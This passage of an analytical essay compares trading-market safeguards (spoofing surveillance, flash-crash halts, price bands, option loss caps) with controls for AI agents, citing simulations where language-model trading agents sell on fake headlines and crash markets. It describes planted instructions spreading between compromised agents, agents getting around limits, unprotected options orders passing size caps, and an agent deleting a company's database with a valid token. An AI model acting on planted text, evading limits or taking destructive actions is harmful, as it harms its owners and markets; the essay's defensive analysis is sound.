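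Insurers spent years defining what counts as a hack under cyber policies, and AI agents now raise new questions about when those policies should pay, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). In the PocketOS deletion, the agent used a valid token and nobody broke in, so an insurer whose policy covers only intrusions could argue that no hack took place.

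Insurers still vary widely in how they treat AI risk. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that one US insurer, Berkley, introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion in 2025, while others may prefer to cover the risk for an extra premium. Some British insurers are writing AI cover into their main commercial policies while American ones concentrate on exclusions, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. The chief executive of Marsh, a large insurance broker, warned in October that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). The warning is plausible because so much ordinary software now contains AI, though brokers have an interest in making it, since they earn their living by arranging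 cover.

Two companies could therefore suffer the same leak of 40 home addresses, and only one might be insured for it. Before the accounts department lets agents send e-mail, it should ask the company's insurer to state in writing whether it covers such leaks. If the insurer excludes them, the company will have to compensate its employees out of its own funds, which gives it a stronger financial reason to hold or restrict the e-mails.

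## Harms that trading limits miss, and halts across a whole market

Money limits don't catch every harm in trading either. A trader can manipulate a price with orders that are each small enough to pass, and firms that stay within their own limits can still crash a market together. Regulators deal with these harms by other means. If those means work without a common unit of size, supervisors of agent fleets might be able to use them too, and it would matter less that e-mails, unlike orders, have no such unit.

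### Thirteen messages that move a price

A trader who spoofs places orders they intend to cancel, to mislead others about supply or demand. Suppose buyers are bidding $40.00 for a share, and a trader wants to sell 10,000 shares at $40.05. The trader's desk has a cap of $5m on each order and $20m on all its orders together.

1. The trader offers 10,000 shares at $40.05, an order worth $400,500.
2. The trader places six orders to buy 20,000 shares each at prices just below $40.00. Each is worth about $800,000.
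3. Other firms' algorithms detect the extra demand and raise their bids. One of them buys the 10,000 shares at $40.05.
4. The trader cancels all six buy orders.

The trader has made $500 more than selling at $40.00 would have made, and could make $50,000 by repeating the trick 100 times a day. The largest order used less than a fifth of the single-order cap, and all seven together used about a quarter of the $20m. Thirteen messages are also far too few to reach a message limit.

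An honest trader could send the same 13 messages, for example by placing the buy orders in good faith and cancelling them when bad news arrived. Only the trader's intention differs, and it can't be inferred from any single order. But if a trader cancels large buy orders right after a small sale 100 times in a day, it becomes hard to believe the orders were honest.

Article 13 of RTS 6, which the UK publishes in a chapter called *Resilience of Trading Systems*, therefore requires firms to look for patterns. An automated system must cover all the orders a firm submits, including its clients', and be able to replay them in enough detail for analysis. It must produce alerts by the start of the next trading day, or by its end if people do part of the work. Staff compare each suspicious sign with the firm's other trading and report possible breaches to the compliance function, which may have to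 notify the venue or send the authorities a suspicious transaction report. Once a year, the firm must check whether the system raises too many false alarms or misses too much. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/522* (2016) sets out indicators of manipulation that firms can use as a starting point.

A spoofer can hide from a broker's system by selling through that broker and placing the false buy orders through another. Neither broker sees the whole pattern, but the venue does. Venues have their own duty to detect and report suspicious orders (European Commission, 2016).

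### Replaying an agent's day

This kind of surveillance suits agents because it looks for combinations of actions and doesn't have to add up their sizes. Suppose an accounts agent with a $10,000 payment cap splits an $18,000 invoice into two payments of $9,000. Each payment is under the cap, but software that searches the log for several payments against one invoice would find them. It could also find a supplier whose bank details were changed on Monday, before a payment on Tuesday, and changed back on Wednesday.

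The company needs a complete log, which a tool gateway can supply for the routes it covers. It also has to write its own list of suspicious patterns, since no regulator has published one for accounts departments. A language model could read the log overnight, when its review wouldn't delay any invoices. Unlike a live monitor with Anthropic's design, it could also read the suppliers' e-mails. An instruction planted in an e-mail might make the language model miss something, but couldn't make it approve a payment.

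Overnight surveillance still comes too late to protect employees whose home addresses an agent has sent to a supplier. In trading, surveillance also deters misconduct, because a trader who expects an investigation has a reason not to spoof. An agent has no career or savings to lose, so surveillance has to deter the people who run it. Their company can use the findings to correct the agents' permissions before the next day's work.

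*The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes that financial regulators run their own monitoring agents, which would receive anonymised data from many firms and search for collusive or destabilising patterns that no firm could detect alone. A similar system for invoices could detect one thief's bank account in the records of ten companies, provided the companies agreed to share their data. Someone would also need to be able to lift the anonymity to warn the affected companies.

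### Algorithms that learn to trade less

Learning algorithms can harm a market by trading too little, and a cap on order size won't reveal that. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* summarises experiments on this by Goldstein, Winston Dou and Yan Ji. Their simulated market contains speculators who receive information about an asset's value, a market maker who sets prices, "noise traders" who buy and sell at random, and long-term investors who don't respond to the information.

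The researchers replaced the speculators with programs that use Q-learning, a method of trial and error. Each program keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every state of the market. After each trade it revises one entry, in simplified form like this:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × outcome

The outcome combines the profit from the trade with the estimated value of the position it leads to, and α is the weight given to new experience. If an entry is 10, α is 0.1 and the outcome is 4, the new value is 9.4. A program usually picks the action with the highest value but sometimes tries another, though less often as it gains experience.

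Speculators who each trade aggressively on their information move the price against one another and earn little. A cartel would trade less and earn more. The programs' profits rose towards the cartel's level when there was either little or a lot of random trading, but not when there was a moderate amount.

With little random trading, an aggressive trade shows up clearly in the price. Once the price crosses a threshold, the other programs start trading aggressively too and everyone's profits fall, so each program learns to hold back. With a lot of random trading, programs hold back because of a bias in how they learn. A good aggressive trade sometimes loses money by bad luck. The program then lowers its estimate of that trade's value and seldom tries it again, so it never corrects the mistake. It does correct overestimates, because it keeps choosing an overrated action until the losses bring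 the estimate down. Goldstein calls the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

Both make the market less liquid, and prices reflect less of what the speculators know. In a follow-up experiment, when the asset's value rose, programs that could plan ahead pushed the price above that value, profited from traders who follow trends, and then let the price fall back. The programs did all this without communicating, and nobody had designed them to collude. Regulators have traditionally looked for communication or intent before acting against collusion, and Goldstein suggests that this approach may have to change.

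Goldstein also considers the results credible for real markets, because an algorithm, unlike a human volunteer, doesn't behave differently in a laboratory. But the simulated market is much simpler than a real one, where firms use different algorithms and keep changing them. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that the punishment mechanism appears only under certain conditions, while the learning bias persists even in efficient markets. Reid and colleagues cite some evidence from outside finance, a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose by roughly 36% after stations with only one or two competitors adopted algorithmic pricing.

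Agents that sell office supplies could do the same. If three suppliers' agents each learn that the others match price cuts, the price of a box of paper might settle at $6 instead of $5. The accounts department would then pay $6,000 for 1,000 boxes, which is $1,000 more than at the lower price but still well within its $10,000 cap. The suppliers gain from this, so they have little reason to investigate. Reid and colleagues therefore want the marketplace's operator to watch for synchronised price moves and to be able to suspend the agents involved. The trading approach applies here because the agents' actions are prices.

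### The flash crash of 2010

According to the SEC and CFTC's joint report on the crash of 6 May 2010, a mutual fund group wanted to protect its shares against a fall. At 2:32 p.m., in an already unsettled market, it started an algorithm to sell about $4.1bn of E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The group set the algorithm to sell 75,000 contracts, targeting 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how little time the sale took.

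| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The algorithm starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-mini falls by about 3% as high-frequency firms, which had been buying, also sell |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency firms trade more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, but buy only about 200 more than they sell |
| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange's software pauses trading for five seconds |
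| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price soon begins to recover |

The algorithm treated volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. But much of the volume came from high-frequency firms passing the same contracts back and forth. If volume rose from 20,000 to 100,000 contracts a minute, the algorithm would raise its sales from 1,800 to 9,000 a minute, even if the number of long-term buyers had not increased.

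The pause worked well. CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, reported that the E-mini reopened at 1056.75 and reached 1097 within three minutes, a rise of almost 4%. The algorithm had sold only about 35,000 contracts by then and kept selling during the recovery, so the price recovered because buyers returned.

A money limit would probably not have prevented the crash, because a large fund group can have good reasons to sell $4.1bn of futures. A price collar that compared each order with the latest price would have followed the market down. A better-designed algorithm would have helped. The same group had earlier taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, using methods that took account of price and time.

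Firms' own safety controls made matters worse in individual shares. When prices moved beyond preset thresholds, many firms' systems stopped trading so that staff could check for errors. Each firm had a sensible reason to stop, but together their withdrawals removed most of the buyers, and some shares traded for a cent.

Spoofing may also have contributed. CME Group's staff examined an hour of trading that included more than 3 million messages and at first found no evidence of illegal activity. Five years later, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a British trader, with manipulating the E-mini, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but how much he contributed to the fall remains disputed. The case shows that after-the-fact surveillance can take years, even when every message is on record.

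### Circuit breakers and price bands

In 2010 each US share traded on several venues, and a venue that slowed its own trading could send orders elsewhere. Two weeks after the crash, the SEC's chair, Schapiro (2010), told a Senate committee that the exchanges and FINRA had proposed pausing trading on every venue at once. Trading in an S&P 500 share would stop for five minutes if its price moved by more than 10%. A trial began that June.

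These pauses came only after a trade at an extreme price, so a single mistaken trade could trigger one. On 31 May 2012 the SEC approved a replacement, limit up-limit down (described in its *Investor Bulletin*), which prevents such trades by setting a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the band is 5% either way, so a share that has averaged $40 can trade only between $38 and $42. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

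A separate circuit breaker covers the whole US stock market. It halts trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, again at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%.

The bands were severely tested on 24 August 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower after a slide in markets abroad. Trading was halted 1,278 times that day. Markets Media's *August volatility draws SEC scrutiny on ETFs* quotes an estimate that more than 1,000 of the halts, about 85%, were in exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a collection of shares and trade like a share themselves. An ETF's price normally stays close to the value of its holdings, because traders buy the ETF when it is too cheap. But nearly half of the securities that ETFs held had not started trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened, because of safeguards against a sell-off, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC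 report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Without those prices, traders couldn't tell what an ETF was worth, so its price fell until it too was halted. The SEC's study found that opening procedures and trading rules had made the volatility worse, according to The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*.

A halt can also cause the selling it is meant to stop. In January 2016 China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker, which ended trading early on two of its first four days before it was withdrawn. Many observers blamed investors who rushed to sell before the circuit breaker closed the market. The American version halted trading four times in March 2020. The market reopened in an orderly way each time, though prices kept falling for several more days.

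Circuit breakers are therefore far from perfect, even in the markets they were built for. The five-second pause in 2010 worked under favourable conditions. It stopped one contract on one exchange when the price was clearly falling too fast, and it was so short that it cost the traders almost nothing.

### A common exposure that a larger fleet does not dilute

Agents in different companies could also fail together, because many of them run on the same few models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring agents, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have 80% of the market for the underlying models. A flaw in one provider's model could quickly affect every product built on it. *Selling Spirals* (Frazier, 2024) reports that Gary Gensler, a former SEC chair, predicted the same kind of failure in finance. He expected people to look back on a future crisis and find that everyone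 had relied on one model or one source of data.

Nagaraj and Lee show why adding agents doesn't reduce this risk. In their model, each agent causes some harm through errors of its own, averaging μ per episode. In a proportion p of episodes, a common shock such as a bad model update also makes every agent cause additional harm M. Averaged over a large fleet, the agents' own errors even out, but the shock hits all of them at once. If p is no larger than 1 − τ, expected shortfall, the average harm per agent in the worst 1 − τ of episodes, approaches

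M × p / (1 − τ) + μ

In their example, M is 1, p is 3%, μ is 0.15 and τ is 95%. Out of 1,000 episodes, 30 contain the shock, and all 30 are among the worst 50. The average harm per agent over those 50 episodes is 30/50 + 0.15 = 0.75, compared with 0.18 over all episodes. In a simulation with 2,048 agents, it was 0.752. Without a common shock, the average over the worst 50 would have fallen towards 0.15 as the fleet grew. The numbers are illustrative, but the reasoning would hold for others. If the accounts department expanded from 200 agents to 2,000 on the same model, the harm per agent in a bad episode would stay about the same and the total would be ten times as large.

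The obvious remedy, using several models, probably reduces the common exposure without removing it. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Frazier cites, expects trading to involve more models and more diverse strategies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* adds that even a single provider offers several families of models that fail in different ways. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that different models tend to fail similarly, since prompts that defeat one model's safeguards often work on others.

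Nagaraj and Lee also show that agents with nothing in common can still fail together if they respond to one another. In one simulation, each agent's harm rises with the average harm the others cause, by 10% of that average in normal times and 60% under stress. No shock hits the agents directly, yet harm averages 0.29 in the worst 5% of episodes, compared with 0.17 overall. Firms with different algorithms similarly reacted to one another's sales in the 2010 crash, as did the agents in the crashes that Wang and Saxena simulated. However, Nagaraj and Lee assume that agents copy one another more under stress, and they suggest experiments to test this.

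A company can separate agents in advance, which helps in both cases. If each compromised agent passes planted instructions to two others on average, an outbreak that takes hold reaches about 80% of a large fleet. Dividing the fleet into four isolated groups cuts that to about 20% of the fleet, unless an attacker gets into several groups at once. Besides not sharing passwords, the groups must be unable to message each other, because one agent can persuade another without breaking into anything.

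### Who could halt agents everywhere?

Separation inside one company doesn't protect against a faulty update that reaches thousands of companies on the same morning. In a stock market, the venues would stop trading. For agents, the model provider seems the most natural substitute for a venue, since an agent can't continue without its model. A provider could suspend a faulty version for every customer within minutes, but this would also stop all the agents doing useful work on that version, some of them halfway through a payment. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* treats an outage at a major provider as a disaster to insure against. A provider also can't stop a model that people run on their own computers, and it can usually see what an agent requested but not what happened to the supplier or the database afterwards.

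Cloud platforms could disconnect the computers that agents run on, but they know even less about what the agents are doing, and they would also stop much ordinary software. Payment networks come closest to a trading venue. They receive messages with an amount, a sender and a recipient, and can refuse them. If agents at 300 companies suddenly began paying the same new account, a network could hold the payments while somebody investigated. It could not stop agents from sending e-mails, deleting database tables or publishing blog posts.

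Reid and colleagues explain that no central party on the open internet has the authority to shut down everybody's agents. In a shared marketplace where companies deploy agents under agreed rules, the operator can have that power. For such marketplaces, they recommend compulsory delays before transactions take effect and circuit breakers that work in stages, first slowing activity and eventually pausing it completely. They also advise keeping some triggers secret so that agents can't exploit them. Secrecy might also avoid the rush to sell that China's published thresholds may have caused.

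An operator that can halt agents still needs to know when to do so. In a market, price can serve as the trigger because it combines thousands of traders' decisions into one public number, and a sudden fall in that number is itself much of the harm. Reid and colleagues suggest measuring how closely agents' actions move together, for example how many customers' agents switch energy supplier at once. That could work well in an energy marketplace, where a wave of switching drives prices up and sets off another wave.

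In offices generally, correlation is a much weaker sign of harm. Accounts agents everywhere pay suppliers at the end of the month, which would set off a correlation-based alarm every time. But a faulty model update that attached the wrong file to one e-mail in 1,000 could disclose private data at thousands of companies without visibly changing the number or timing of messages. Researchers have proposed mapping which agents influence which others, but Reid and colleagues report that the infrastructure to do this in open environments doesn't exist.

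The objection that trading has harms that its limits miss therefore only partly succeeds. Overnight surveillance needs a good log and a list of patterns, and a company can build both for its own agents. A market-wide halt needs a price to trigger it and a place to apply it. Some marketplaces and payment networks have both, but most of the work companies give agents happens outside them.

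## A test case: language-model agents that trade

The accounts department differs from a trading desk in that its agents run on language models and most of their actions have no amount of money attached. When a trading control fails there, either difference could be the cause. Language models may be too unpredictable or too easy to fool for any limit to contain them, or the limit may have nothing to measure. Agents that trade help separate these explanations because they run on language models but send orders with a price and a quantity.

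Language-model agents that trade are already common. By September 2026 the US broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts set up for agents to trade. A typical agent reads prices, news and company filings, keeps notes on its earlier trades, and decides what to buy or sell. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviews 185 studies, 80 of which tested a system all the way from market data to trading decisions. Only 47 of those 80 stated their assumed trading costs, so this research is weak evidence about whether the agents make money. It is easier to test whether a limit can contain the agents.

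### Designs and code without enforced limits

Wang and Saxena rated 15 academic designs for trading agents on nine measures, four of which concern how an agent copes with a market shock. No design got full credit on any of those four, and 12 got no credit on at least one. A low rating means only that a paper doesn't describe a control, so Wang and Saxena also had Claude Sonnet 5.5 audit the code of the seven designs with public code, three times each. The three audits agreed on 56 of 63 ratings.

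None of the seven releases enforces a position limit or a stop-loss outside the language model. A stop-loss is an instruction to sell once the price falls to a set level. In TradingAgents, the most popular design, the stop-loss is a field that the model fills in when it writes its report. In FinAgent, it belongs to a strategy that the program never runs. QuantAgent's paper describes a stop-loss and a separate agent for managing risk, but its code contains neither.

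These are research prototypes, and the missing limits do no harm until somebody connects the software to a brokerage account. The audit therefore shows which limits the designers left out, but not whether those limits would have worked. Wang and Saxena tested that by building a simulated market and switching the limits on.

### How three models react to a headline

They first measured how real models trade. GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash each received 108 market descriptions, three times each. In every description, the model held 300 shares in one of three companies, either just bought or at a 3% loss. The share price had changed by between −6% and +6% over five minutes. Half the descriptions also included an unsourced report that US regulators were investigating the company's accounts.

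With the headline, Luna sold in 77% of cases, and DeepSeek and Gemini sold in all of them. When they sold, the models nearly always sold all 300 shares. Without the headline, Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had fallen 6% and the position was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had only just acquired the shares.

The models also acted on hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three sold everything in response to a fake press release that had cost the company Emulex $2.2bn of market value in 16 minutes in 2000. Gemini sold in only 28% of decisions when given a false tweet about Barack Obama that hackers had posted from the Associated Press's account in 2013, and most of its other replies identified the hoax. But when the researchers replaced Obama's name with "the President", Gemini sold in 96% of decisions, so it had apparently been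 recalling the incident rather than evaluating the claim.

Language models are therefore easy to fool in this setting, although Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions on the tweet and a similar hoax about an explosion at the Pentagon. The simulation could then test whether limits contain fooled agents.

### 400 agents in a simulated market

The simulated market trades one share with a true value of $100. "Value traders" buy when the price is below $100 and sell when it is above. For every dollar of difference, they trade 80 shares a second. If other traders sell steadily, the price falls until the value traders buy at the same rate:

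fall in dollars ≈ shares sold per second / 80

A program that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes sells 200 a second, so the price should fall by about $2.50. In the simulation it fell by 2.6%. A program that sold 220,000 shares in five minutes made the price fall by 9.2%, about as much as in the 2010 flash crash.

Wang and Saxena then added agents that traded with the frequencies measured for each model. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, the time TradingAgents had needed in their tests. The agents did not all decide in the same second.

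Four hundred agents hold 120,000 shares, as many as the slower program sells. If a fake headline reaches 14 in 15 of them and those agents all sell within four minutes, they sell about 467 shares a second, enough to lower the price by nearly $6. The actual average fall was about 9.6%. The difference is probably because each agent sells everything in a single order while the market becomes less able to absorb sales. None of the runs with 200 agents crashed when the agents split each sale into four orders, compared with about nine in ten when they didn't.

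Wang and Saxena defined a crash as a fall of at least 5%. The headline crashed the market in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% with 200, and every run with 300 or more. With 400 agents, the market crashed in every run, whichever model the agents used. An attacker who had bet on a fall would have profited without breaking into any of the agents.

Some agents also made crashes worse without any false news. The large selling program lowered the price by 9.2% on its own and by 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents, which sold as their losses grew. When these agents decided every minute instead of every four, the fall reached 35.9%. Luna agents did not deepen the fall, because they did not sell on price changes alone.

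### What the limits prevented

The researchers tested three controls that operate outside the model. A freeze blocks new orders for ten minutes if the price falls by more than three standard deviations within a minute. Hard limits cap each agent at 300 shares and stop it from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position. Corroboration lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it. The table gives the average largest fall, in per cent, with 400 DeepSeek agents.

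| Control | Fake headline | Slower selling program | Large selling program |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Agents without controls | 9.6 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Freeze | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Hard limits | 3.6 | 3.3 | 9.2 |
| Corroboration | 0.1 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Freeze and hard limits | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |

The freeze worked against all three shocks, and it reduced the fall after the headline to 1.1% with each of the three models. The hard limits were weaker against the headline because agents sold before they had lost anything, and 6% of those runs still crashed. Corroboration did not help when agents reacted to prices. It also failed when a second outlet repeated the false story, and the market crashed in 88% of those runs if the check missed half of 400 agents.

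Wang and Saxena also simulated the price bands that US exchanges use. The bands did not pause trading after the fake headline in any of 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents. Each band is centred on a five-minute average price, which falls as the agents sell. A price that slid steadily from $100 to $92 over four minutes would therefore stay just inside the band. The freeze reacts sooner because it compares the fall within one minute with the market's normal variation.

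That sensitivity also causes false halts. In an hour without any shock, the freeze stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times, which could keep the Gemini agents from trading for 24 minutes. Raising the threshold to five standard deviations cut the averages to 0.2 and 1.5. The freeze and the hard limits together still kept the fall in each shock within 1.5 percentage points of the fall without agents. The company running the agents can measure both the false halts and the protection, so it can choose how many false halts to accept.

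### Selling at a limit and stopping at it

In Wang and Saxena's simulation, the price collapsed after 400 of 450 shocks because the agents sold when they reached a 3% loss instead of stopping. In calm conditions, one agent that sells 300 shares lowers the price by 12 cents. If 400 agents do so at once, they lower it by $48 before any buyer responds. The freeze didn't help because the stop-loss orders bypassed it.

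Many investors would still want the stop-loss. *Beyond Forecasting* describes agents for prediction markets, where people trade on the outcome of future events, and *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) combines both kinds of limit. Its software closes any position that loses more than a fixed share of its cost. It also stops the agent from opening new positions when the account has fallen too far below its peak:

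drawdown = (highest value − current value) / highest value

If the account once held $10,000 and the threshold is 20%, the agent can't open new positions when the account is worth less than $8,000. Both rules are reasonable for a single small account, but they become dangerous when hundreds of accounts hold the same share and sell it at the same loss.

In the simulation, owners did better when their agents stopped, even though a halted agent can't sell a falling share. When the share's true value fell by 8%, 400 uncontrolled agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their owners ended up four to six percentage points worse off than if they had held their shares. With the freeze and hard limits, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value.

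That comparison favours holding, because simulated value traders always know the right price and never run out of money. A real share can keep falling, and an investor whose agent has stopped still owns it. A limit that halts trading therefore prevents the agent from making the fall worse but doesn't cap the owner's loss.

### How far the simulation can be trusted

The results don't predict how many agents would crash a real market. The simulation has one thinly traded stock, every agent owns it, and most tests give them all the same number of shares. When the agents decided at different intervals, from one minute to ten, 400 of them crashed the market in only 13% of runs, but 600 did in 97%. It took more agents to crash a deeper market. With five times the depth, 1,500 agents crashed the market in every run. Robinhood has about 100 times that many agent accounts, but 1,500 of them would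 have to hold the same stock and react the same way.

Some results also depend on only nine model answers for each market state. When the researchers resampled these answers, the share of runs in which 800 Gemini agents turned the slower selling program into a crash ranged from 0% to 100%. The main result is less sensitive to resampling because the models sold so consistently. In a further check, Luna made each decision live after the headline, responding to prices its own agents had moved. The market crashed in nine of ten runs with 200 agents, as it had with the recorded decisions.

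The finding that the freeze and hard limits contain a crash is more robust than the estimated size of any crash. Across 15 variations of the market and agents, these controls kept the average fall within 1.1 percentage points of the fall without agents. However, the simulated agents could only buy, sell or hold, so they couldn't write a script or open another account to get round a limit. The experiment therefore tests the effect of enforced limits but doesn't show how hard they are to enforce.

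### A $200 order with no ceiling on its loss

Even in trading, a limit can apply to the wrong measure of size. A call option gives its buyer the right to buy shares, usually 100 in the US, at a fixed price (the strike) until a set date. If the buyer uses the option, the seller must supply the shares at the strike, whatever they then cost.

Suppose an agent sells one call with a strike of $100 and receives $2 a share, or $200. If the share price S is above $100 when the option expires, the agent's loss in dollars is

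loss = 100 × (S − 100) − 200

If the share price is $110, the agent loses $800. At $200 it loses $9,800, and at $500 it loses $39,800. The potential loss is unlimited because share prices have no maximum. Yet the order's price times quantity is $200, so it would pass a $500 cap.

The agent could protect itself by also buying a call with a strike of $105, at $1 a share. Once the share price passes $105, the second option gains a dollar for each further dollar the first one loses, so the agent can lose at most $400. If it drops the second option, the order contains half as many contracts but has no limit on its loss.

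An attacker could persuade an agent to do this without lying. Wang and Saxena (2026) point out in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* that the protective option usually expires worthless, so a text that calls it a drag on returns is generally accurate. A filter for false statements would not flag it. The existing cap used the wrong measure, but software can still catch the resulting order by calculating the largest possible loss from all its parts combined and rejecting any order whose loss has no limit.

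### Options agents already in use

Few of the systems now available make that calculation. In October 2026, Wang and Saxena examined 26 options-trading systems, including eight that brokers provide for their customers' agents. They found that 17 could trade without a mandatory human step and 13 could incur an unlimited loss, including six of the eight from brokers. Four of those 13 capped order size, which would not stop the $200 call. Of the 22 systems that could place orders, 10 enforced some limit outside the model, but only four calculated the maximum loss before trading.

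The details resemble older trading failures. The broker Webull's software contains limits on value and quantity, but the code that checks option orders never uses them, the same defect that Knight Capital's $2m limit had. Another broker, tastytrade, requires a trial run before each order, but the agent that requests the trial can also approve the result. Interactive Brokers asks the customer to approve every order, but a customer could easily mistake the sale of an uncovered call for a routine way to collect $200.

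Robinhood and the broker Alpaca avoid the problem by not letting agents sell unprotected options. Agents can still lose a great deal there, for example if they have to buy shares for far more than the market price, but the loss is capped whatever the agent does.

These counts describe what the systems' documents and code allow. Wang and Saxena chose nine of the 26 for their variety, so the totals don't show how common each weakness is. Of the other 17, which they didn't select this way, 11 could reach an unlimited loss. One person scored the first systems and a language model helped score the rest, but they didn't measure how closely a second person would have agreed. Wang and Saxena found no public report of an autonomous options agent incurring such a loss.

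### What order checks cost, and what they miss

*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested order checks on two language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. In 1,680 simulated 12-minute sessions, the models either bought 40 lots (the simulator's unit of quantity) or acted as market makers, offering to buy and sell at the same time. In some sessions, a program checked each order before it reached the market. In others, the program also capped the model's total open buy orders and total open sell orders.

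Neither model broke the simulator's conduct rules while buying. As market makers, both sometimes traded with themselves by sending an order that matched one of their own. Sonnet did this in 10 of 30 sessions without checks, and in two of 30 with a one-sentence reminder about conduct in its prompt. It never happened with checks in place, because the software rejected any order that would match the agent's own. Haiku had rarely made the mistake, and with the reminder it traded less but its conduct did not detectably improve.

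The checks reduced Sonnet's two-sided trading by about 15%, mostly because of rules other than the cap on the total. Of 89 rejected orders, 63 exceeded a limit on the number of prices at which an agent could have open orders, and only nine exceeded the cap. A company could therefore recover much of the lost trading by relaxing one rule, but it can identify that rule only if it records why each order was rejected.

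Nandi and colleagues also explain why an absence of alerts can be misleading. Suppose the software never lets an agent have more than 20 lots on offer, and the alarm for suspicious displays goes off at 30. The alarm will never go off, however the agent behaves, so the absence of alerts shows only that the limit works, not that the agent has learned to follow the rules.

Order checks can also miss a pattern of small orders, just as money limits miss spoofing. A search program that used no language model found ways to split up misleading orders and benefit from moving the price without triggering any conduct alarm in 2,400 test sessions. A detector trained on similar patterns caught all 2,400, but it also flagged 15 of 100 sessions by a legitimate market maker. When the researchers asked Sonnet to design such schemes, it refused in all 240 rounds. The refusals are weak evidence about other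 models or prompts, and they don't prevent someone from using a search program instead.

The test used two models from one company, trading a single instrument, but its results still support checks outside the model over instructions given to it. The same check prevented both models from self-trading, while the reminder's effect differed between the two.

### Which explanation fits the accounts department

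The experiments suggest that hard limits can contain language models. Wang and Saxena's agents treated a fake headline as true and tried to sell everything, but the freeze prevented a crash because it depended on market prices, whatever the agents' reasons for selling. A cap of $200,000 a day in the accounts department would likewise limit payments even if a forged e-mail deceived all 200 agents.

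How much protection a company needs still depends partly on the model. Luna ignored some hoaxes that fooled DeepSeek, and hundreds of agents on one model can make the same mistake within minutes. Agents with browsers and code tools can also get around a limit in ways the simulated traders could not. Better models could make harmful requests rarer, and a gateway could block more of these workarounds, but an e-mail, unlike a trade, would still have no size to limit.

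These experiments also do not show what a limit on e-mails would achieve, because every action they tested was a trading order. A falling price triggered the simulated freeze, and the department's e-mails have no comparable signal.

More rigorous enforcement would not solve this. *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes translating a firm's rules into Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, and letting an agent act only if software can prove that the action obeys them. One example rule forbids trades worth more than 10% of the firm's available daily capital. If the firm has $50m available, the software can prove that a $4m trade is allowed and an $8m trade is not. A rule against sending suppliers confidential information would first need a formal definition of "confidential". If that definition missed some confidential information, the software could prove that sending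 it was allowed.
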